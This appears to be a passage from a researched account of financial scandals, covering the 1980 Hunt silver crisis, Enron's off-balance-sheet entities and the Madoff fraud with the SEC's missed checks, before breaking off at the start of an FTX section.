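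### The rules of January 1980

On 7 January, with silver at about $36, Comex limited the positions of large speculators and applied the limits to contracts they already held, so the Hunts and others would have to cut their futures substantially over the next three months. On 21 January the exchange restricted trading in silver futures to liquidation, except for genuine hedgers. The Chicago Board of Trade imposed a similar restriction the next day. Speculators could still close positions, but no new speculators could buy from them. Spot silver fell $10 to $34 on 22 January.

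On 23 January Comex told brokers to count the accounts of Bunker, Herbert, Lamar, Herbert's son Douglas and IMIC as one towards the position limit. This left out some of the family, including the Huddlestons. When the Huddlestons missed a $19 million margin call the next day, Bunker promised that it would be met and, according to Bache's witnesses, orally guaranteed their future debts. He would not sign a written guarantee because he didn't want their silver counted with his under the limit.

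From 4 February, large positions also required $60,000 of initial margin per contract. By then high prices were also weakening the market, because industrial users were buying much less silver and people were queuing to sell old coins and family heirlooms.

Goldschmidt told the Senate that position limits would have helped if the exchange had set them in September. He thought limits on existing positions amounted to forced selling, and he wanted limits in place before such positions arose, as they already were in farm commodities. He was hardly neutral, since his own customers had been among the biggest buyers. The CFTC later extended limits to more futures markets.

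### From missed payments to the bank loan

The Hunts had taken on an especially large debt just before the peak. Philipp Brothers, a metals dealer owned by Engelhard, had sold futures to protect its stock of silver from a fall in price. As silver rose, it had to pay margin on those futures in cash, while its gains on the metal were only on paper. It feared it might need another $3 billion. In January the Hunts agreed to buy 28.5 million ounces from it for about $1.04 billion, with $434 million due on 31 March. They also handed over 5,698 of their own futures contracts, which the dealer used to cancel an equal number it had sold.

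By March, banks were refusing the Hunts new loans. Many cited the Federal Reserve's pressure on banks not to finance speculation. Barclays also worried that if the Hunts defaulted, selling so much silver collateral might push the price below what the bank needed to recover its money.

On 13 March IMIC told Merrill Lynch that it could not meet a margin call of about $44 million on time. Four days later the Hunts told Bache that they had no cash for another $44 million. Both brokers accepted silver instead. But the clearinghouses would take only cash, so Bache had to pay them about $22 million a day on the Hunts' behalf. By the morning of 26 March it had paid $156 million.

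On the evening of 25 March, Herbert told Jacobs that the family had no cash or silver left to give. Four other brokers, however, were still receiving cash from the Hunts. When Bache asked Comex to close the silver market, Comex officials called other firms, heard that the Hunts were paying them, and refused. Comex did reduce initial margins by a third, which freed about $80 million for Bache.

The brokers began selling, and on Thursday 27 March spot silver closed at $10.80, down from $15.80 the day before. At that price, selling the Hunts' remaining positions would have left Bache's parent with a shortfall of $122 million, against a net worth of about $146 million. Merrill Lynch was in less danger, because other Hunt accounts there held several hundred million dollars. But it had no written guarantee that it could use the brothers' money to cover IMIC's losses. According to the SEC, the brothers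 signed one only on 1 April, after long negotiations.

By then the Hunts owed about $1.75 billion, excluding margin calls. Engelhard released them from the remaining purchase in return for 8.5 million ounces of silver it held as collateral and a share of their oil licences in the Canadian Arctic. The family's main oil company, Placid, then borrowed $1.1 billion from 13 banks to pay off the other silver debts. A new partnership took over the brothers' remaining silver, which avoided another immediate forced sale. Bache got its money back, which the SEC staff attributed to prices steadying after 27 March and to Placid and the banks being willing to refinance the family, neither of which was certain that day.

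### Was the market manipulated?

The CFTC brought charges in 1985, accusing the brothers, IMIC, Nahas, Waltuch and others of acquiring more than 100 million ounces of bullion while building futures positions equal to half of annual world production, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hunt Brothers Accused of Manipulating Silver Futures in ’79 and ’80*. The investigation had taken nearly five years, partly because information from abroad was hard to get, and the agency never got a statement from Nahas. The Hunts called the charges baseless. Bunker settled in 1989, accepting a $10 million penalty and a ban on commodity trading without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$10-Million Fine Levied on Nelson Bunker Hunt*.

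The year before, a jury had decided a private case brought by Minpeco, a Peruvian minerals company that had sold silver futures short in late 1979 and lost heavily when the price rose. After a six-month trial, the jury found the three Hunt brothers, IMIC and Mahmoud Fustok, a racehorse owner related by marriage to the Saudi crown prince, liable for manipulation, monopolization, fraud and conspiracy, and awarded Minpeco $65.7 million. Williams explains in *The predicament of economic analysis in the courtroom*, a chapter of his 1995 book *Manipulation on Trial*, that the law tripled this sum and that earlier settlements reduced the amount owed to about $132 million. The Hunts had turned down a last offer to settle for $30 million.

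The Hunts' share of the silver market depends on how the market is defined. At the end of 1979, their futures made up 9% of all open contracts on the two exchanges but equalled about 76% of the silver that the exchanges had certified for delivery. Minpeco's expert, the Harvard economist Hendrik Houthakker, defined the market narrowly, as three expiring contracts and the deliverable silver already in the warehouses. He left out other silver because he understood that it took a few weeks to process for delivery, but the defence offered evidence that it took very little time. In ruling on whether the verdict should stand, the trial judge, Lasker, held that the jury was entitled to believe Houthakker (*Minpeco, S.A. v. Hunt*, 1989).

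The jury also had to decide whose silver to count together. Judge Morris Lasker had told the jurors to consider the monopoly claims only if they first found a conspiracy. Minpeco's analysis covered 48 accounts, and the defendants disputed 17 of them. Lasker agreed that the evidence did not prove the defendants controlled all 17. Two members of the Huddleston family, for instance, had merely traded in a similar way. He upheld the verdict because the disputed trades made up only about 12% of the silver the defendants allegedly controlled in one contract, and 2% to 4% in the other two.

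Some evidence links the Hunts to the Conti group. Nahas lent the Hunts $29.5 million between January and March 1980, and on 26 March Bunker announced a plan to issue silver-backed bonds with other bullion owners, including members of the group. But both came after the peak, so they are weak evidence of a joint plan in the autumn of 1979.

The Hunts argued in their defence that they had bought silver to protect themselves against inflation, and that self-interested exchange officials had changed the rules on them. Other investors had similar reasons to buy. Goldschmidt mentioned falling confidence in the dollar and agreed that the crises in Iran and Afghanistan had played a part. Some Comex governors, or their employers, did have large short positions and were losing money as silver rose. Reason's *Money*, an article from the time, raised the possibility that traders with an interest in cheaper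 silver had manipulated the price downwards. In February 1982 the CFTC's chairman reported that a review had found no evidence proving a conflict of interest by any board member, but that doesn't settle what their motives were. Even if the governors acted out of self-interest, that would help explain the crash but not the rise from $9 to $36 before the position limits.

IMIC had done most of its futures buying by September, when silver was still well below $20, so it doesn't readily explain the jump to $50 four months later. The Hunts' purchases of metal may explain more. About two-thirds of the increase in their holdings between July and December was physical silver, which left less for anyone who had to deliver.

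Williams, who testified for the defence, objected that Minpeco never identified which kind of manipulation it was alleging. He distinguished four kinds: cornering or squeezing the market, spreading false rumours of a shortage, making a temporary show of wanting to hold the commodity, and buying so much that the price moves. They leave different evidence. A squeeze should make silver for immediate delivery expensive compared with silver for later delivery, whereas heavy buying might raise both prices. If the kind of manipulation isn't specified, an expert can't easily test the allegation and a defendant can't easily rebut it.

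### A statistical test

Bredin, Potì and Salvador (2023), in *Revisiting the Silver Crisis*, tried to measure manipulation using monthly futures prices from 1974 to 1990. They started with the convenience yield, the benefit of having silver now rather than a promise of silver later. A manufacturer with silver in stock, for example, can keep its factory running. They estimated this yield from the gap between the prices of the two nearest futures contracts. Dividing it by the price of silver gives a ratio much like a share's dividend yield.

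They then worked out what this ratio would be if each of three types of trader alone set the price. "Fundamentalists" forecast rationally over the long run. "Speculators" also forecast rationally, but only one month ahead. "Manipulators" look one month ahead and expect the opposite of the rational forecast, so if the rational forecast is a rise of $1, they expect a fall of $1. The model takes a weighted average of the three predictions, and each type's weight goes up when its prediction for the previous month was closer to the actual ratio than the others' were.

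The combined model fitted the data better than fundamentals alone. Its correlation with the actual ratio was at least 0.74 over the whole period, compared with less than 0.6 for fundamentals before and after the crisis. Manipulators' weight never exceeded 50%, and on average it was significantly lower than speculators' weight in every period tested, including May 1979 to April 1980. Bredin and his co-authors found very little evidence of manipulation and concluded that speculation had dominated before and during the crisis.

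The paper's second conclusion is stronger than its test supports. In the crisis months, the average weight of speculators was slightly lower than that of fundamentalists, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). The test did not establish that speculators mattered less, but it did not establish that they dominated either.

The trouble with the first is that it defines a manipulator as someone who expects the price to move against the rational forecast. Somebody cornering silver has no reason to expect that. The model would classify a trader who buys up supply and correctly expects the price to rise as a speculator. A squeeze would also raise the price of the nearest contract relative to the next one, and the model would treat this as a higher convenience yield, as though silver had become more useful to its owners. The crisis period contains only twelve monthly observations,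 in a market that once fell $10 in a day. Bredin and colleagues say that they are not formally testing the court's judgment. Their results are evidence against a market driven by irrational contrarians, which neither Minpeco nor the CFTC had alleged.

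## How Enron moved debt into separate entities

Enron, a Houston energy company, left much of its debt out of its published accounts, whereas adding up the records would have exposed Archegos's swaps and the Hunts' futures. Enron reported revenues of $100 billion for 2000, and at the end of that year investors valued it at more than $60 billion, or 70 times its earnings. Its main growth business was trading contracts to deliver gas and electricity. The traders needed large lines of credit to settle each day's deals, so Enron had to keep an investment-grade credit rating. Its new power plants and broadband networks were expensive and typically brought in little cash for one to three years. Borrowing to pay for them would have endangered the rating, and issuing shares would have reduced earnings per share.

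Enron sold assets to affiliates that it left off its balance sheet. In October 2000, managers told the board's finance committee that such affiliates held $27 billion of the company's $60 billion in assets, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002).

### The 3% test and Chewco

A company normally has to consolidate the entities it controls, which means adding their assets and debts to its own. Under accounting practice at the time, it could leave out a special-purpose entity if an independent owner controlled the entity, invested equity worth at least 3% of its assets, and kept that money at risk throughout. The other 97% could be debt, which the company itself might guarantee.

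In October 2001, Enron's board set up a committee to investigate these arrangements. The committee's *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) describes how an entity called Chewco failed the test. Since 1993 Enron had shared an investment partnership, JEDI, with the Californian public pension fund CalPERS. In 1997 Enron wanted to buy CalPERS out for $383 million, but without a new partner it would have had to put JEDI's debt on its own balance sheet.

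Chief financial officer Andrew Fastow first proposed to run the new partner, Chewco, himself. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose this to shareholders. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow and was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply, ran it instead. No outside investor could be found, and by the end of the year Chewco had this funding:

| Source | Amount |
|---|---|
| Barclays loan, guaranteed by Enron | $240 million |
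| Advance from JEDI itself | $132 million |
| Barclays "equity loans" to two entities that owned most of Chewco | $11.4 million |
| Kopper and his associate William Dodson | $125,000 |

The last two rows come to 3% of the total. Barclays and Enron had worded the equity loans so that the bank could call them loans and Enron could call them equity, which was not unusual then. But Barclays also required $6.6 million in cash as security, which JEDI supplied. The $6.6 million secured by that cash was not at risk, so Chewco had at most $4.9 million of qualifying equity, or about 1.3% of the total.

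JEDI's accounting treatment depended on Chewco's, so Enron should have consolidated both from 1997. When it did so in November 2001, it added $711 million to its reported debt for 1997 and $628 million for 2000. The $6.6 million deposit therefore determined the treatment of a debt about a hundred times larger. Under the same rule, Enron might have kept that debt off its books legally if a real outsider had contributed a slightly larger sum.

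Powers and colleagues could not establish why nobody fixed the shortfall. They had no power to compel testimony, and Fastow and Kopper refused to answer most questions. The head of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, testified that the firm had known about the $11.4 million but not about the cash security.

### How a Raptor worked

The four entities called Raptors hid losses rather than debt. Enron owned stakes in other companies, revalued them every quarter and counted the gains as income, so it would have to report losses if their prices fell. Many of the stakes were too large or too hard to sell for an outsider to insure against those losses, so in 2000 Enron created the Raptors as its own insurer.

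The first Raptor used an entity named Talon. LJM2, a partnership that Fastow managed, invested $30 million in April 2000 to satisfy the 3% test. Enron put in a $50 million promissory note and $537 million, at market prices, of its own shares and rights to receive more. In return, Talon gave Enron a note for $400 million. Talon had $617 million in assets and $400 million in debt, which left $217 million to pay out on any insurance. Most of that $217 million existed because Enron had valued the shares at 35% below the market price, on the grounds that Talon could not sell or hedge them for three years.

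Under an unwritten understanding, Talon would not insure anything until LJM2 had received at least $41 million. Enron paid Talon that amount for a put option, the right to sell Talon 7.2 million Enron shares at $57.50 each, and Talon passed the money on to LJM2. Enron shares were trading at $68 at the time. LJM2 had now recovered its investment and made a profit, so it had little reason to resist terms that were bad for Talon, even though on paper it still had $30 million at risk.

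Talon then entered into total return swaps on about $734 million of Enron's investments. If an investment fell, Talon owed Enron the loss, and Enron recorded that claim as income. Enron and Talon dated the swaps 3 August, although they agreed many if not all of them in mid-September. Shares in Avici Systems, a technology company, had peaked at $162.50 on 3 August and were at $95 by the end of September. The earlier date let Enron offset almost $75 million of losses on Avici alone.

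Insurance normally moves a loss to somebody else, but Talon had almost nothing to pay Enron with except Enron's own shares. A 40% fall in those shares would have cut what it had available to pay claims from $217 million to about $2 million, before it paid any. In October 2000 Enron promised to cover any fall in the shares below $81, which protected Talon by moving that loss back to Enron. Talon still owed more than it had by mid-December. Raptor III was weaker still because it held stock in The New Power Company, an Enron offshoot, and insured Enron against a fall in that same stock.

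Enron first had the four Raptors guarantee each other for 45 days, long enough to cover the year-end accounts. By late March 2001, two of them were short by $504 million. Enron committed more of its shares and recorded a loss of only $36.6 million. The table gives Powers and colleagues' calculation of the Raptors' effect on pre-tax earnings, in millions of dollars, excluding the cost of closing them.

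| Quarter | Reported | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2000 | 364 | 295 |
| October–December 2000 | 286 | −176 |
| January–March 2001 | 536 | 281 |
| April–June 2001 | 530 | 490 |
| July–September 2001 | −210 | −461 |
| Total | 1,506 | 429 |

### Loans recorded as trading

Profits from revaluing investments bring in no cash, so analysts may start to doubt them. Enron covered part of the gap between its profits and its cash with prepaid transactions, or prepays. In an ordinary prepay, a customer pays now for gas or oil that the seller will deliver over several years. In Enron's deals with banks, the commodity trades largely cancelled out, so Enron received cash at the start and repaid it later with interest, as with a loan.

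Enron recorded the debt as a trading liability and the borrowed money as cash from operations. It raised at least $8 billion this way from 1995 onwards, according to staff evidence to the U.S. Senate (2002). Chase had arranged about $3.7 billion of it by 2001. Enron typically approached Chase near the end of a reporting period, when it wanted to show more operating cash flow, according to a U.S. Senate (2002) account. The banks understood how Enron would report the money, and internal messages quoted to the U.S. Senate (2002) indicate that they went along with its wish to keep the deals hidden from outsiders.

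Neal Batson, the examiner in Enron's bankruptcy, put its debt at the end of 2000 at $22.1 billion, more than twice the $10.2 billion it had reported on its balance sheet.

### What the directors and auditors knew

In February 1999 Andersen gave the board's audit committee a page rating several of Enron's accounting practices as high risk. The lead auditor wrote in notes for the meeting that many of them "push limits", and a colleague later confirmed through a lawyer that the committee had heard this. The committee's chairman did not remember the phrase. When the finance committee considered the first Raptor in May 2000, Enron's corporate secretary wrote on the presentation, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". The finance committee recommended the Raptor, and the full board approved it the next day.

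The directors told the Senate subcommittee that managers had concealed the real problems. This was partly true. Most did not recall being told about Kopper's role in Chewco, and Powers and colleagues found that managers restructured the Raptors in March 2001 without informing the board. But directors also failed to pursue their own questions. In October 2000 the finance committee asked for a review of what Fastow earned from his partnerships. Charles LeMaistre, the director responsible, twice asked a pay official about senior officers' outside income. He did not name Fastow because he did not want to start gossip. He got no answer and dropped the matter. A year later Fastow told him by telephone that he had made $45 million from the partnerships, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

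In February 2001, 14 Andersen partners met to discuss whether to drop Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and decided to keep Enron. Andersen had earned $5.7 million from advising on the Chewco and LJM deals, on top of its audit fees. *The Fall of Enron* (Healy and Palepu, 2003) looks for part of the explanation in such incentives among the intermediaries that investors rely on. An Andersen spokesman dismissed the board committee's findings as self-serving and repeated that Enron had withheld vital information about Chewco (Los Angeles Times, *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*).

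### Could investors have worked it out?

In the January 2007 *New Yorker* article "Open Secrets", the journalist Malcolm Gladwell argued that Enron was a mystery, in which the facts are available but people fail to interpret them, rather than a puzzle, which needs a missing fact. According to *Malcolm Gladwell on Enron* (2007), he thought Enron had disclosed what shareholders needed in its complicated footnotes. One of his examples was a group of Cornell business students who studied Enron in 1998, found signs that it might be manipulating its earnings and recommended selling the shares at $48. Some statistical scores based on published accounts also flagged the company.

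Powers and colleagues rejected the common description of the LJM partnerships as secret. Enron's 2000 annual report disclosed about $500 million of revenue from contracts with the Raptor entities. These contracts offset changes in the value of Enron's investments. Net profit that year was $979 million, so a careful reader had good reason to ask who was on the other side of the contracts and how they could pay.

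Enron's filings left out important facts about its deals with the partnerships. Enron reported paying $123 million for options on its own shares, but not that they were a bet on the price falling. It also did not disclose that it had bought back assets it had sold to the partnerships, sometimes within months, or that two Raptors had paid LJM2 $82 million before they insured anything. There is some evidence of unwritten promises to protect the partnerships from losses on three sales. Enron assured investors that the terms were comparable to those between unrelated parties, but the Powers committee found no sign that anyone had checked. Even after months of work with Enron's own records, the committee could not tell which transactions some of the footnotes referred to, and an outside investor was unlikely to do better.

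Joe Nocera of the *New York Times* objected to Gladwell on other grounds, arguing that investors could not have discovered some of Enron's lies however closely they read its accounts, according to Talking Biz News' *Nocera has a problem with Gladwell's Enron story* (2007). Chief executive Jeffrey Skilling, for example, left scripted remarks about the broadband business's troubles out of a conference call.

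Gladwell's argument works best for the Raptors, where the footnotes contained enough to make a reader suspicious but not enough to show what was wrong. It works poorly for Chewco, which Enron had not disclosed as a related company, and for the prepays, which the accounts described as something other than loans. The Cornell students showed that an outsider could distrust Enron's earnings, but they wrote two years before the first Raptor existed, so their work doesn't show that anyone could have understood the later structures.

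### From October to 2 December 2001

By late summer 2001 the Raptors were again short by hundreds of millions of dollars, and Enron closed them on 28 September. On 16 October it announced a $544 million after-tax charge as a result. The same day, Chairman Kenneth Lay told analysts that shareholders' equity would fall by $1.2 billion. About $1 billion of that reduction corrected a simple error in which Enron had counted the Raptors' promises to pay for Enron shares as an increase in its equity.

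Newspapers then reported on Fastow's partnerships, and on 22 October Enron disclosed an SEC inquiry. Fastow went on leave two days later. On 8 November Enron said it would restate its accounts back to 1997 because of Chewco and a similar failure in an earlier LJM deal. The restatement cut past profits by nearly $600 million, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Wrestling with Reform*.

The extra $628 million of debt for 2000 was small next to the $10.2 billion already in the accounts. But lenders now knew that the accounts were wrong and had no way to tell what else was missing. Such uncertainty is especially dangerous for an energy trader, which sells promises to deliver months or years ahead. Trading partners who doubted Enron could demand cash as security or take their business elsewhere, and either response made the doubts more justified, as in a bank run.

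Enron's debts also contained rating triggers, clauses that let lenders demand early repayment or more security if its credit rating fell below a set level. Some triggers covered affiliates outside the balance sheet. Osprey, for example, had sold $1.4 billion of bonds backed by Enron's shares, so the backing lost value just as Enron got into trouble.

Dynegy, a smaller Houston rival, agreed in November to buy Enron. On 28 November Dynegy abandoned the deal and the rating agencies cut Enron to below investment grade. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December.

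The Raptors set off Enron's collapse, and the Senate subcommittee called them the gimmick that finally brought the company down. However, it is unclear whether Enron would have survived without them. In April 2002 the company announced that it might have to write down its assets by as much as $24 billion, far more than the Raptors had concealed.

### What the rules still allow

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 led to a requirement that companies explain significant off-balance-sheet arrangements, and it barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. *Accounting at Energy Firms after Enron* (Bassett and Storrie, 2003) predicted that the reforms would increase the quantity of financial reporting but not necessarily its quality. That objection is serious if the problem was unreadable footnotes, but it applies less to loans that appeared in the accounts under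 another name.

In 2003 the US accounting standards board replaced the 3% test for most such entities with a rule that the company that would bear most of an entity's losses or receive most of its gains must consolidate it. Enron bore nearly all the risk in Talon, so under this rule it would probably have had to consolidate Talon. Since a revision took effect in 2010, a company must instead consolidate an entity if it has the power to direct the activities that matter most to the entity's results and also has a significant share in its losses or gains.

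A company can still keep an entity's debt off its balance sheet if someone else really holds that power, or if unrelated parties share it, even when the company could lose a lot of money. It must then disclose the most it could lose, usually in a footnote.

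## Customer assets missing at Madoff and FTX

Bernard Madoff sent his clients statements listing shares that did not exist, whereas Archegos's shares, the Hunts' silver and Enron's power plants were real, even if few people knew how much debt was behind them. Madoff's New York brokerage had a well-known and genuine market-making business, which stood ready to buy and sell shares throughout the day. He also managed money for clients, but this was a Ponzi scheme, in which clients who withdrew were paid with other clients' deposits. Madoff said in court that the fraud began in the early 1990s, CBS News reported. It ended on 11 December 2008. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which failed in November 2022, received its customers' money, but much of it then went to a trading firm under the same control.

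### What Madoff claimed to be doing

Madoff called his strategy "split-strike conversion". According to the Justice Department's charges (2009), he promised to invest clients' money in about 35 to 50 shares from the S&P 100, an index of large American companies. He also promised to buy put options, which pay out if the index falls below a set level, and to sell call options, which bring in a fee but give up any gains above a set level. Suppose the shares are worth $100, and the options take effect at $98 and $103. Ignoring the price of the options, the client can lose at most about $2 and gain at most about $3. The options narrow the range of outcomes, but the client should still lose money in a falling market.

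Harry Markopolos, a derivatives specialist at a Boston investment firm, saw Madoff's returns in about 2000, when his employer asked him to copy the strategy so it could compete. He spent less than four hours on the checks he described to Congress in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos* (2009). Madoff had reported losses in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500 index had fallen in 28. The returns had a correlation of 6% with that index, and Markopolos would have expected 30% to 60%. He then looked up the trading figures for S&P 100 options in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that not enough options existed for a fund of Madoff's size.

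The options Madoff claimed to hold were better evidence of fraud than his returns. A remarkable record might come from skill or from some other kind of cheating, and researchers later built statistical tests to look for such records. But Madoff's claimed positions required more options than existed on exchanges. He could still have claimed to trade privately with banks, but then some bank would have had to take the other side of billions of dollars of contracts, and investors who asked around could not find one.

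Clients received trade confirmations and account statements listing purchases that Madoff had never made. When he pleaded guilty, he said clients could not have discovered this from the documents, according to CNNMoney's *Read what Madoff told the judge* (2009). His own firm was also the custodian, which was supposed to hold the clients' shares, so they had no statements from an outside bank to compare with his. At the end of the year he reported that the money was in US Treasury bills, which, as Markopolos pointed out, left auditors with no share positions to inspect.

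### The complaints

The SEC's inspector general, David Kotz, spent eight months investigating why the agency had missed Madoff's fraud and published a 457-page report in August 2009. He summarised it for the Senate in *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), which lists six substantive complaints the SEC had received about Madoff.

| Date | Source | What it alleged | What the SEC did |
|---|---|---|---|
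| 1992 | Complaint about an investment firm that placed all its clients' money with Madoff | "100%" safe investments with high, very steady returns | Investigated the firm and briefly examined Madoff |
| May 2000, 2001 and October 2005 | Markopolos | Impossible returns and options volumes; by 2005, about 30 warning signs and a "highly likely" Ponzi scheme | Nothing until 2006, then an enforcement investigation |
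| May 2003 | A hedge fund manager | Options trades that did not show up in exchange volumes; no independent custodian | Examination by the Washington office, mainly in 2004 |
| April 2004 | Internal emails that SEC staff found at another investment firm | Step-by-step reasoning that Madoff must be misrepresenting his options trades | Examination by the New York office in 2005 |
| October 2005 | An anonymous investor who had withdrawn more than $5 million | A sophisticated scheme "on a massive scale" | No separate examination |
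| December 2006, repeated with more detail in March 2008 | A "concerned citizen" | More than $10 billion of a late client's assets mixed with the firm's; two sets of records | No separate examination |

Kotz dates Markopolos's second submission to March 2001, but Markopolos remembered it as about October. Articles in *MAR/Hedge* and *Barron's* also questioned Madoff's returns in May 2001, and SEC staff later had copies of both.

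### What the examiners did

A witness in the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Memorandum of Interview* (2009) identified the firm in the 1992 complaint as Avellino & Bienes. The SEC suspected that the firm was a Ponzi scheme and made sure its customers got their money back. The money came from Madoff, and the staff do not seem to have asked whether he had taken it from other clients. They looked at records from the Depository Trust Company (DTC), which tracks the shares each brokerage holds, but they got those records from Madoff. Kotz thought there was an excellent chance that the SEC would have uncovered the fraud that year if it had asked DTC directly.

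By 2003 the staff suspected a different crime, front-running, which means trading for oneself just ahead of a customer's large order to profit when the order moves the price. The suspicion was reasonable because Madoff's market-making business handled many such orders, and Markopolos had also thought front-running possible at first. He dropped the idea after a trip to Europe in 2002, when private bankers told him that Madoff was still accepting their money. A front-runner would have turned it away, because a larger fund would have diluted his profits and made him easier to catch.

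Front-running requires real trades, so examiners looking for it had little reason to ask whether the trades had happened. The Washington team based its plan on a tip about front-running and left out the hedge fund manager's questions about custody and options volume. It drafted a letter asking the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), the brokers' regulator, for Madoff's trading data but never sent it, saying the data would take too long to review. Kotz testified at the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010) that the request would have returned very little data, because Madoff was not trading for these clients.

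The New York team started eight months after its colleagues found the emails. Madoff told the examiners that he had no advisory clients, then that he had four, then "closer to 15". He also said he had stopped using options after January 2004, but some of his trade confirmations for 2005 listed them. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), which FTI consultants prepared, found that the team did not contact the funds that had invested with Madoff. Its members believed they might be legally liable if they did.

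Madoff had also named Barclays as the bank that cleared his trades in London, so the SEC's New York office wrote to Barclays in May 2005. The bank replied that he had recently opened an account, that it had no recent transactions, and that the bank's British affiliate had a trading relationship with a Madoff company. Nobody at the SEC contacted the affiliate, and the examiners testified that the official who received the reply had not shown it to them. That month, the examiners learned from Madoff that the SEC's Washington office was already examining him.

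In late 2005 the SEC's Boston office, which found Markopolos persuasive, sent his complaint to New York and followed up to make sure someone was working on it. Markopolos told the New York branch chief in an email (*Exhibit 0289*, 2005) that Madoff was probably running a Ponzi scheme and that there was only a slight chance he was front-running. New York's enforcement staff distrusted Markopolos because he was not an insider and had mentioned a reward. Kotz noted that Markopolos could have claimed a reward only if Madoff was front-running, which Markopolos thought unlikely.

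When the enforcement staff asked a colleague about the earlier examination, he replied that these were "basically some of the same issues we investigated" (SEC, *Exhibit 0288*, 2005). He was wrong about the central allegation, because the examiners had investigated front-running instead.

The enforcement staff asked the NASD if Madoff had held any options on a particular date, and when the NASD said he had not, the staff did not follow up. They also drafted a letter to the European firms he claimed to trade with but decided not to send it. In 2006 Madoff gave them his DTC account number and assumed they would call DTC the following Monday. "I thought it was the end, game over," he later told the inspector general, according to the ABA Journal, but nobody called. The investigation's main result was that Madoff had to register as an investment adviser, and the SEC did not examine him in that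 role before he confessed.

The SEC twice received an answer from an outsider that cast doubt on Madoff's trading. Neither was proof, because Barclays had pointed to another company that might have handled the trades, and the NASD's answer covered only one date. But either answer would have led an examiner to ask a further question, and Madoff had no genuine trading partner who could have answered it.

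Kotz found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had a corrupt connection to Madoff or that senior officials had interfered. He blamed inexperienced teams, supervisors who kept their work narrow in scope, and pressure to finish a set number of examinations a year. Madoff also sat with junior examiners for hours and told them he was on the shortlist to be the SEC's next chairman.

The failed examinations probably increased the losses. Madoff told hesitant investors that the SEC had examined him, which reassured some who had doubts.

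### The missing check

FTI's consultants later did this check for Fairfield Sentry, one of the funds that channelled investors' money to Madoff. Madoff's trade confirmations for 26 January 2005 implied that the fund held 35,682,300 shares in 14 large companies. DTC's records for the same day showed that his whole firm held 90,200 shares in those companies, and most of these probably belonged to the market-making business. The confirmations for this one client therefore showed almost 400 times as many shares as DTC recorded for the whole firm.

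FTI also compared trading volumes. On 14 March 2005, Madoff's statements for two funds run by Kingate Management showed trades in 1,643,600 shares of the software company Oracle. His firm had reported about 136,850 to the NASD's trade-reporting system for all its business in Oracle that day. For every stock and day that FTI tested, the Kingate figure was at least twice the total the firm had reported.

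Kotz agreed with a senator that a single phone call or letter would have exposed the fraud. FTI wrote, a little more cautiously, that the data would have raised a serious warning that would probably have led to discovery "with further inquiry". Two of Madoff's claims complicated such a check. He said that he traded in Europe, although the market there for American shares was thin before New York opened and could hardly have absorbed his orders. He also reported on some days that Fairfield's entire portfolio was in Treasury bills. Foreign institutions can also hold these, so DTC could not have ruled them out, and an examiner needed to pick a day when the statements listed shares.

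Investors could not have done this because the funds, their advisers and their auditors had no legal right to the firm's trading data. Only the SEC, the NASD, the Nasdaq exchange and the clearing companies could see it. Investors could still stay away, and several private firms did, after concluding from much the same warning signs that Madoff's account of his trading made no sense.

The SEC's examinations office accepted all 37 of FTI's recommendations. One would require examiners to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party.

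### How much money was lost

Irving Picard, the trustee who recovers money for Madoff's customers, put the principal they lost at $17.5 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Bernie Madoff Victims' Recovery Rises to Nearly $10.5bn*. The $65 billion figure that the ABA Journal and many others gave for the Ponzi scheme includes decades of invented profits.

The two figures can differ greatly. Suppose a client paid in $1 million and received statements showing a return of 10% a year. After 13 years the statement would show about $3.5 million, but the most the client could have lost in cash is $1 million. If the client had withdrawn $1.2 million along the way, the cash loss would be zero, and the extra $200,000 would have come from other clients' money. A client who had planned a retirement around the $3.5 million would still feel poorer by that amount.

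By 21 August 2026 Picard had recovered or agreed to recover about $15.485 billion, according to the Madoff Trustee (2026). This is about 88% of the lost principal, but only about 24% of the $65 billion shown on customers' statements. Some of the money came from funds that had invested with Madoff. A separate Justice Department fund, which made its final payment at the end of 2024, paid nearly 41,000 people and brought their total recovery to 93.7% of their losses, according to Axios' *Some Madoff victims recoup 94% of losses as process concludes* (2024).

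### Why it lasted so long and ended so quickly

Unlike Archegos, Madoff faced no margin calls on his clients' portfolio, because he had invented it and decided what it was worth. He could continue the fraud as long as deposits and cash on hand covered withdrawals. The steady returns he reported attracted new clients and gave existing ones little reason to leave.

Years before the scheme failed, Markopolos thought it was running short of cash. In June 2005 a colleague heard that Madoff was trying to borrow from a large European bank. In 2007 another firm was marketing a fund that let an investor with $1 million borrow $2 million more and put all $3 million into Madoff's strategy. Madoff's reported returns had also dropped from double digits in the 1990s to single digits after 2000, which reduced what he owed. The attempted loan is the strongest of these signs, because honest managers also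 reported lower returns after 2000 and the firm selling the leveraged fund may simply have wanted higher fees.

In the 2008 crisis, investors worldwide needed cash. Many hedge funds held assets that they could not sell without pushing prices down further, whereas Madoff claimed to hold shares in America's biggest companies, which anyone can sell in a day. Markopolos argued that fund managers therefore went to Madoff first, because they considered him their safest and most reliable source of cash. Withdrawals exceeded new deposits, and he confessed within weeks. Markopolos was an outsider and gave no totals for the withdrawals, but his explanation fits the timing. If he is right, the clients whose withdrawals caused the collapse did not have to suspect a problem, unlike depositors in a typical bank run.

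### FTX and Alameda

Sam Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019, and kept much of the control over both. Alameda became FTX's largest customer, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *U.S. v. Bankman-Fried* (2026). FTX's software automatically closed an ordinary customer's positions when the customer's collateral ran too low. The software exempted Alameda and let its account go below zero, so Alameda could in effect borrow other customers' deposits without their knowledge.

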